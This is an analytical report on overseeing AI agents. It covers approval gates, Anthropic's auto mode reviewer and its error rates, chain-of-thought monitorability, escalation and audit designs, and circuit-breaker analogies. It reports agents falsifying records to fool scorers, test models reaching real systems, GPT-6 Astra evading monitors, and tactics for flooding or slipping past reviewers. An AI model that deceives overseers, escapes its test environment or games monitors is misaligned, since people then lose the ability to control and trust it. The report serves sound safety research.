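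But a large number of actions also gives the defender more chances to notice something. Suppose a monitor has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of recognising any one action as hostile. If those chances are independent, she has an 83% chance of recognising at least one of the 17,600 actions. As the June 27 alert shows, recognising one action may not be enough, because someone also has to realise that it belongs to a larger attack.

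Investigators can read the records later, with less time pressure, but they must be able to trust what the records show. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had altered parts of the record so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. The observed changes were small. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, but a human auditor would have read the same false record.

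### Other incidents

In an earlier case, people deliberately used an AI agent to attack others. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

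Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. The attackers therefore had their own approval gates, where they accepted some delay to keep control of the decisions that mattered most to them, and they let the agent work at its own speed between them.

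Several other incidents, like the Hugging Face case, began in security tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three in which a misconfigured test environment gave its models access to real systems. The company had reviewed 141,006 test sessions. At one minute per session, a person would have needed 2,350 hours to review them, more than a year of full-time work.

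That review missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January, because it didn't cover the sessions where the incident occurred. Anthropic found the incident only after examining those sessions, and disclosed it on September 9.

Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests by the outside firm Irregular in May 2026. It guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. According to Google, the model stopped by itself each time, but only after it had gained access.

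| Incident | When it began | What first revealed it | When people understood it | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Before mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detected suspicious activity | Over the next ten days | Anthropic banned accounts as it found them |
| Hugging Face breach | July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face detected it, largely with AI | OpenAI identified its own agents on July 20 | Many agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face responded |
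| Intrusion into OpenAI's systems | July 19, 2026, for the most serious phase | A monitoring tool raised an alert | The same day, in part | Responders began ending the test runs after 5½ hours |
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January 2026 | A further check of old sessions | By September 9 | It was over before anyone noticed |
| Google's test incidents | May 2026 | The model reached real systems and stopped | Irregular describes a notification in late July | The model stopped after gaining access |

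In most of these cases, software or a later review gave the first sign, and people then worked out what it meant. None clearly shows a person watching live activity and stopping an attack before it did harm. Such successes may be common, but companies are less likely to publish reports about commands that someone refused.

### The dispute over machine speed

Security firms' figures suggest that defenders usually have far less time than OpenAI had. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike, which advised OpenAI on its investigation, put the average in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The monitor in the earlier latency example, who needed 60 seconds to stop an attack, would stop the average intruder with 28 minutes to spare but would be 33 seconds too late for the fastest.

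She would have that time only if she saw the alarm immediately. If she takes 45 seconds to judge each alarm and 38 others are ahead of it in the queue, the average intruder will have moved on before she can respond. For a typical attack, then, the number of waiting alarms may matter more than how quickly she judges each one.

CrowdStrike sells products for detecting and stopping intrusions, so it benefits if customers worry about speed. Its figures also cover only the intrusions it observed. By a rough comparison, the Hugging Face breach was slower than CrowdStrike's average. Nearly two hours passed between the first command an agent ran on a Hugging Face server and the first confirmation that agents were running commands on several servers.

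In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the fast-spreading WannaCry attack in 2017, argues that AI did not bring machine speed to hacking, because attacks have been automatic for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, reached a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, a human monitor who took a minute to stop the first infected machine would find about 130 more.

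Hutchins also argues that language models are slow compared with ordinary programs. WannaCry could infect hundreds of computers in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. He says most criminals have little reason to switch to AI because they can already buy tools that work. He bases this on more than ten years of studying their systems, but doesn't give a measured rate of AI use. He concludes that organisations should concentrate on prevention, which stops even the fastest attack and needs no AI.

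He's right that speed is an old problem. But a worm like SQL Slammer attacks every machine in the same way, so one repair can protect all of them. The agents in the July breach were much slower than a worm, but they found another way out within two days of OpenAI's repairs. This ability to keep looking for new routes is a better reason than speed to treat AI agents as a new problem.

The breach also partly supports his case for prevention. Agents used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and in June they exploited one that OpenAI had shared across many tasks. Nobody would have had to react quickly to remove those credentials. But the agents also used flaws that weren't publicly known, and nobody can repair a flaw before learning that it exists. Strict limits on what each system can reach may still reduce the damage.

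### Attacks that leave no record

Published incidents are a biased sample, because someone had to notice each one. The agents at OpenAI were noisy, with their scanning setting off the June alert and the July 5 alert coming after they had overloaded a service. A quieter group with the same abilities might have stayed in the package store for much longer. An adaptive attacker who knew how defenders detect attacks would try to be quiet, so the most successful attacks are probably the most underrepresented.

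Companies also have to decide that an incident is worth publishing. Raftari notes that Google reportedly didn't disclose the Gemini cases at first because it judged that they had caused no damage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results. That count is a minimum, and calculating a rate would also require the number of agent runs and the number of unnoticed cases.

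Large attack counts can mislead. A new web server with nothing on it may receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day, according to MalwareTech. When a company says it faces billions of attacks, it's usually counting this background traffic. Blocking nearly all of it is weak evidence of how well the company would do against one patient intruder.

Comparing two independent reviews of the same records can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose the first review finds eight incidents, the second finds six, and four appear in both. The second review found half of the first one's incidents, so we can guess that it found half of all incidents, which puts the total at about twelve. Together the reviews found ten, leaving about two undiscovered. This works only if incidents missed by the first review are no more likely than others to be missed by the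 second. An attacker who hides well would probably escape both, making the estimate too low.

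## Automated reviewers and their error rates

Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, approves or blocks actions in place of a person. It blocked 89% of the planted commands in the test where paid testers blocked 13.6%. But an independent study of auto mode found that it let through 81% of unsafe actions. The difference comes largely from which actions each test included and how clearly the user had authorised them.

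### From proposed action to verdict

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on March 24, 2026, as a preview for teams (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's engineering account from around the launch, describes three tiers of agent actions. The first tier needs no review and covers reading files, searching them, and any action the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any command. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also skip review because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to another agent.

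The reviewer is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It removed the contents because an outsider would plant instructions there. For the thirty-first prompt, the reviewer would not receive the planted text. It would receive a command to send passwords to a server that the programmer hadn't mentioned, which should be enough reason to block the command.

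The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If an agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and contents, the reviewer became worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate of the combinations tried, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. According to Anthropic's documentation, by November 2026 the reviewer also received the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a report on whether there was any.

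A separate program scans whatever the agent reads and attaches a warning to suspicious text. To succeed, an attacker who plants text must therefore mislead the agent despite any warning and get it to take an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that never received the text.

The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before deciding.

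| | Misses, agent exceeding its instructions | Misses, artificial data theft | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 5.7% | 0.4% |

The second stage can't recover anything the first one missed, so adding it can only raise the miss rate, but it removes about 95% of the false alarms. When calculated from the first column of misses, $d'$ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage makes the reviewer better at telling the two kinds of action apart, as well as making its threshold stricter.

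After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because similar attempts tend to get similar verdicts. Unattended runs have no user to approve actions. The engineering account says that auto mode ended such runs when they reached a limit, but the November documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

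### The figures from the launch

The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. The company doesn't say how many of those were reads or edits that skip the reviewer. If many were, the rate among actions the reviewer checked would be higher.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may miss a larger share of those. The 5.7% figure comes from 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, many of them disguised.

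In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The reviewer identifies this as dangerous but treats the vague request as permission. Anthropic reports that it has tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions and hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

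### A test built on unclear permission

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* around this weakness. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similarly named jobs belonged to other people or other tickets. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they covered, and how much damage a mistake could do.

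The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an isolated environment, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected at least one item that the user hadn't authorised.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands the reviewer checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped review | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
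| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Even a perfect reviewer would have missed the 51 unsafe edits, which make up 36% of the unsafe actions. They happened when the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job and instead edited a project file that listed the stored items, which had the same effect in the test. The agent was using an available tool, not trying to avoid review. In many real systems, deleting a line from a local file wouldn't delete anything on a server. But some companies control their servers through such files, so the missed edits would matter there.

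The reviewer did worse in the first row, where it blocked 30% of the unsafe commands and 32% of the safe ones. Overall, it could not tell them apart in this test. The result varied by task. For job cancellations, the published counts imply that it blocked half of the unsafe commands and about a third of the safe ones. Some agents also retried blocked commands one at a time, which raised the false alarm count when the commands were safe.

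Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer was reacting to how sweeping a command looked. The reviewer missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single item and 78% when the request was broadest, though differences between the tasks explain part of that gap. A command to delete one branch looks routine even if the branch belongs to a colleague. The reviewer would need information about who owns the branch to catch the mistake, but that information is usually in the results that Anthropic removes to protect against planted instructions. Removing those results therefore makes this kind of error harder to catch.

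Auto mode made little difference to the outcome of the tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks in 128.

Ji and colleagues say that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A request to run the tests, for example, is much less ambiguous. The study also used one model, one run per request, and another AI model to label the actions. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 44, and reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The results describe auto mode as of April 2026.

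### The results from August

Anthropic published further tests in August. Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI models, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind.

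A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions in 72 scenarios, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The test is more informative about OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

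Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. Monitors that do well against fixed attacks can do worse against adaptive ones. The day after Anthropic published the results, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about planted instructions.

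Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

| Test | Published | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
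|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 ordinary actions | Around the March 2026 launch | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 52 actions beyond the user's instructions | Around the March 2026 launch | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial data thefts | Around the March 2026 launch | 5.7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, 253 actions after ambiguous requests | April 2026 | 81% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic, planted command in 1,053 sessions | August 2026 | 11% | Not given |
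| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | August 2026 | 7% | Not given |

### Harmless actions stopped for each hostile one

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The next table applies that rate and the 17% miss rate to 10,000 actions. Anthropic measured the miss rate on overeager agents, not attackers, but using the 5.7% from the data theft test instead would change the results only slightly.

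| Hostile actions in 10,000 | Hostile actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Harmless stopped for each hostile one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 40 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 40 | 480 |

The program does far better than the human reviewer in the earlier example, who stopped about 55 harmless actions for each hostile one when 10 in 10,000 actions were hostile. Its false alarms also waste less time, because the agent usually tries another way and nobody has to spend two minutes investigating. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach the limit of twenty blocks through false alarms alone. But false alarms probably come in clusters, since an agent that gets one is likely to try something similar next.

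Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, contained a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of only 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto could have seen the same figure even if every block had been a mistake.

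### One reviewer in every installation

A program doesn't get tired, which fits auto mode's steady block rate in the test with planted commands. Like any approval gate, auto mode avoids the latency problem. It also eases the throughput problem because it can review many sessions at once. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions in parallel and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

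But every installation has much the same weaknesses. If a thousand programmers each independently had a one in ten chance of approving a particular dangerous command, about a hundred would approve it. If a thousand copies of one program reviewed that command instead, nearly all of them would probably give the same answer. An average miss rate of 10% could mean that one dangerous command in ten gets past almost every copy. People share blind spots too, and players of the browser game approved the same harmful script 64.7% of the time, but people vary more than copies of a program.

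Probing is also safer for attackers when anyone can install the reviewer. A person who refuses a suspicious command may raise the alarm, and the attacker has to start again with someone else. With an automated reviewer, attackers can install it themselves and test it as many times as they want without alerting a victim. The company that runs it might notice the repeated attempts, especially if the review happens on its own servers.

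When installations share a weakness, one repair can fix it in all of them. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against Apollo's attacks, it could give every user the improvement, while retraining a thousand programmers would take much longer. Local rules also make installations less alike. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, and a platform manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

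The agent and its reviewer could also share a weakness, because auto mode normally uses one Claude model to check another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

### Monitoring what the agent writes before it acts

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can monitor this text for signs of trouble. Auto mode's reviewer checks actions and ignores the chain of thought, but Anthropic considers the two methods complementary. Reviewing actions can catch a harmful command that followed innocent-looking reasoning, and monitoring the chain of thought can catch a bad intention when the command itself looks harmless.

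*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in monitoring models' written reasoning, but cautioned that this misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could weaken it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI considered whether models could control their written reasoning well enough to defeat monitors, and judged this unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

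Six months later, OpenAI's assessment had changed. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which a model must solve a problem while following an arbitrary rule about its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Following such a rule is harmless, but the same ability could help a model keep evidence out of its reasoning.

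In tests where nobody told the models to hide anything, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the actions. Much of Astra's decline in these tests came from writing shorter reasoning, and the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed when the two models' reasoning was equally long. When OpenAI told the models to sabotage a task and conceal it, monitors with access to the actions did much better than those with only the reasoning. Which evidence is most useful therefore depends partly on whether the agent is trying to hide something.

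Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors in these sabotage tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to harmful tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, though OpenAI also saw some attempts when Astra knew about the monitor but had not been told to evade it. OpenAI says Astra is more likely than its predecessor to respect security limits. It also says that similar declines in its ability to monitor future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

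There is some disagreement about the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that, because of a new design, part of Astra's reasoning isn't in ordinary language, which alarmed safety researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information, which broke the story, of causing undue alarm. The system card says the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some design changes do help models reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder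 to monitor* (2026) likewise reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

A monitor can miss more violations when it sees an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In an AISI simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it had only the actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account gives neither a reason for the difference nor the number of records. The reasoning may have supplied plausible excuses, the problem Anthropic wanted to avoid when it withheld the agent's explanations from its reviewer. In other experiments that Exame cites, however, the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

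## Ways of dividing oversight between people and machines

People and automated reviewers can share oversight in several ways. A program might decide most cases and refer the rest to a person, slow an agent down so that a person has time to step in, or refuse anything outside limits a person set beforehand.

| Design | What software decides | What reaches a person | Time the person has | How an attacker could respond |
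|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective escalation | Actions with low risk scores | Actions with high risk scores | As long as the action can wait | Score low, or flood the queue |
| Random audit | Actions outside the sample | A random sample of allowed actions | Hours or days, if the action has already run | Hide among the commonest actions |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Actions that someone can undo | Payments, messages, permanent deletions | As long as the action can wait | Do harm through steps that look reversible |
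| Automatic pause or rate limit | When to stop or slow the agent | Whether to let it continue | The length of the pause | Stay below the trigger, or set it off on purpose |
| Access limits | Whether a request is inside the limits | Choice of limits, requests for exceptions | Before the agent starts | Misuse what the agent may already do |

### Escalation under a fixed review budget

In selective escalation, a program gives each action a risk score and sends the actions above a threshold to a person. The threshold should depend on how much that person can read. Suppose the program sends a share $H$ of hostile actions and a share $F$ of harmless ones. With $N$ actions, a base rate $b$, time for $B$ careful reviews, and a reviewer who catches a share $h$ of the hostile actions she reads, the expected number she stops is

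$$N b H h \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{B}{N\,(bH + (1-b)F)}\right).$$

The last factor is the share of escalated actions that the human reviewer has time to read. Suppose there are 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them hostile, and the program screening them has the same sensitivity as the human reviewer in the earlier threshold example. The person has 80 minutes, enough for 120 reviews at 40 seconds each, and catches 90% of the hostile actions she reads. If the program escalates more than 120 actions, she reads 120 at random and approves the rest unread.

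| Harmless actions escalated | Total escalated | Hostile actions among them | Share she reads | Hostile actions she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,008 | 9.8 | 6% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 509 | 9.0 | 24% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 107 | 7.3 | 100% | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 4.3 | 100% | 3.9 |

The best threshold sends her just enough actions to fill her 80 minutes, which makes it slightly looser than the 1% row. At 5%, the program sends her more of the attacks, but she stops far fewer. Sorting the queue so she reads the most suspicious actions first would recover most of the loss, though someone would still have to decide whether the unread actions run or wait.

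In this example, the reviewer's catch rate stays at 90% however many actions she reads. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead simulated a reviewer who tires. An AI model scored 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. The reviewer caught every dangerous action she saw until she reached her capacity. After that, her reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

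| Reviews before she tires | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The pattern follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan acknowledges he assumed rather than fitted to data from real people. His simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulation is more useful for showing how much the advice depends on fatigue. When Turan left fatigue out and penalized the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything.

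He also simulated an attacker who floods the reviewer, hiding one malicious action behind harmless ones. If the program escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 of them produce 44 reviews, which exceeds the reviewer's capacity of 25, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. If the program escalates only 26%, the attacker needs roughly 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy. These results assume that the program always escalates the malicious action, but it becomes less likely to do so as the threshold rises.

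A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system's uncertainty was a better guide to its mistakes and reviewers spent less time on correct answers.

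### Random audits of what the program allows

An attacker who learns which actions score low can avoid the reviewer. Random audits make this riskier for the attacker, because a person also reads some of the actions that the program allowed. In the example with the 1% threshold, the reviewer has time for 13 more reviews a day, and the program allowed 9,893 actions without review. If she chose 13 of those at random, her chance of catching any particular attack among them would be about 1 in 800.

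Audits work better when she concentrates them. Suppose a successful attack is worth $G$ to the attacker and getting caught costs $L$. Attacking stops paying when the chance of being caught exceeds

$$\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If an attacker would lose nine times as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, perhaps because they would lose an account that took months to obtain, an attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 10%. A human reviewer who catches 90% of the attacks she reads would therefore have to read about 11% of actions, chosen at random. That would take 1,100 reviews a day across everything the monitoring program allowed, but only five for a class with 40 actions a day, such as running scripts stored in a project.

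Her 13 spare reviews can therefore cover two such classes, leaving three for random checks of everything else. An attacker that knew the scheme would move to everything else, where the chance of a review is about 1 in 3,300, so she should use most of her reviews on the classes where a missed attack would do the most harm. No sampling rate will deter an attacker that loses nothing when caught, though a review may still reveal what it did.

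The three random picks ensure that no class of action is exempt. They add up to about 1,100 reviews a year. If 1 in 100 allowed actions were harmful, she would find about ten a year, but if only 1 in 10,000 were, she would probably find none. A year of audits that finds no harmful actions therefore rules out common failures of the program but is only weak evidence against rare ones.

The sample of actions chosen for human review must also be unpredictable to the agent and to anyone attacking it. An audit can prevent harm if those actions wait for the reviewer's verdict, but it can only limit further harm if they run first.

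### Approval only for irreversible actions

Many designs reserve human approval for irreversible actions. If 500 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, including 8 of the 10 hostile ones, the reviewer gets 95% fewer prompts, and the share that are hostile rises from 0.1% to 1.6%. The experiments on rare targets suggest that she would catch a larger fraction of the hostile actions she sees, and she could take more time over each prompt. The other two hostile actions would run without approval.

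*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways a request for review can reach a person. A fixed rule can require review for certain actions, an agent can ask when it is uncertain, or the software that coordinates several agents can request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or growing costs. The fixed rule is the safest of these against planted instructions, because an outsider who has taken control of an agent can tell it not to ask.

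It is hard to decide which actions count as irreversible. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup and change a leaked password, but can't take back a private document that someone has already read. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, editing a local file that listed stored items had the same effect as deleting the items. An attacker could look for edits of that kind, or split one large change into many small ones that each seem easy to reverse.

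Engineers can also make more actions reversible. An email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days. A person can then cancel an action during that period instead of having to approve it in advance. This reduces the number of approval prompts, but it protects only against harms that someone notices before the period ends.

Raftari would choose between approval and later intervention by applying the latency condition with the shortest observed time to harm and a realistic workload. If harm can occur before a person intervenes, the action should wait for approval. The shortest time is the right one to use because an adaptive attacker has no reason to attack at average speed.

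### Automatic pauses and the Flash Crash

A program can stop or slow an agent before anyone understands what is happening. Raftari suggests two thresholds for a continuously updated estimate of risk. The system blocks the action and ends related runs if the estimate is above the higher threshold, and pauses the agent for a person to review if it is between the two. The organisation has to fix both thresholds before the run begins and test how often they stop harmless work.

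A rate limit caps the damage an attack can do before a person can respond. If an agent can send at most 5 emails a minute and a monitor takes 10 minutes to stop it, the agent can send no more than 50. But 1,200 agents, about the number that used the message board in the Hugging Face incident, could send 60,000 in the same time without any of them breaking the limit. The limit therefore has to cover all the agents together. An attacker can still stay below it by working slowly, but that gives defenders more time to notice.

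Financial markets have much more experience with automatic pauses. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indices fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and stock trading, describe in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* a shortage of buyers for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 stock index, and another for individual stocks. They also warn that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores the price.

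At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, according to the official report quoted in Drum (2010). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders.

Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, but the pause could still help because the software reacted to the state of the market and did not have to judge anyone's intentions. How much it helped is uncertain, since nobody can rerun the afternoon without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds could be too short if a major news event moved the market.

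Pauses also caused trouble that day. Many trading firms had their own automatic stops, and the regulators found that a market can run out of buyers when many firms withdraw at once. Some sellers can then get only placeholder prices, as low as a penny. Separate automatic stops on AI agents that depend on one another could cause a similar failure.

In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial of "circuit breakers" that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes a mechanism, approved on May 31, 2012, that instead prevents trades outside a price range. This blocks extreme trades while letting ordinary ones continue, much as a spending cap on an agent would block a large transfer without stopping the rest of its work.

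Pausing trading doesn't always stop prices from falling. On August 24, 2015, the E-Mini reached its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and the exchange paused it from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. The SEC (2015) reported that a large fund tracking the same index opened 5.2% below its previous close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. A pause gives buyers time to return, but they may not want to buy. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) covers the four trading halts triggered by market-wide rules in March 2020.

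### Five seconds to pause, five years to charge a trader

Finding a suspected manipulator took far longer than stopping the fall in prices. In April 2015, nearly five years after the Flash Crash, the CFTC (2015) announced charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, and his company. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand.

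According to the complaint, Sarao modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at once. As the market moved, the program repriced the orders to stay at least three or four price levels away from the best offer. Other traders could see the orders, but the orders were unlikely to be filled. The CFTC alleged that he used the program on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015 and made over $40 million trading the E-Mini.

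The program adapted to prices, though the complaint doesn't describe it as adapting to investigators. Even so, it kept running for years after regulators published their findings on the crash. An automatic pause responds to a sudden fall in prices, so a manipulator who moves them only slightly on most days doesn't trigger it. Investigators had to connect orders across many days and show what the trader intended.

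Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He also admitted the regulator's allegations in a proposed settlement, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). A court then permanently banned him from trading, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* (2016).

His role in the crash remains disputed. The CFTC alleged that his program put nearly $200 million of downward pressure on the E-Mini in the two hours before the crash and contributed to the conditions that led to it. CME Group (2015), which runs the futures market and so has an interest in the answer, replied that both it and regulators had concluded from their analyses that the market did not cause the crash.

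### Limits on what an agent can reach

Access limits reduce the harm when every reviewer misses an attack. Suppose an automated reviewer misses 17% of attacks, as auto mode did in Anthropic's small launch test, and each missed attack exposes every database the agent can open. An attempted attack then exposes an average of 8.5 databases if the agent can open 50, and 0.34 if it can open 2. To achieve the same reduction through better review alone, the miss rate would have to fall below 0.7%.

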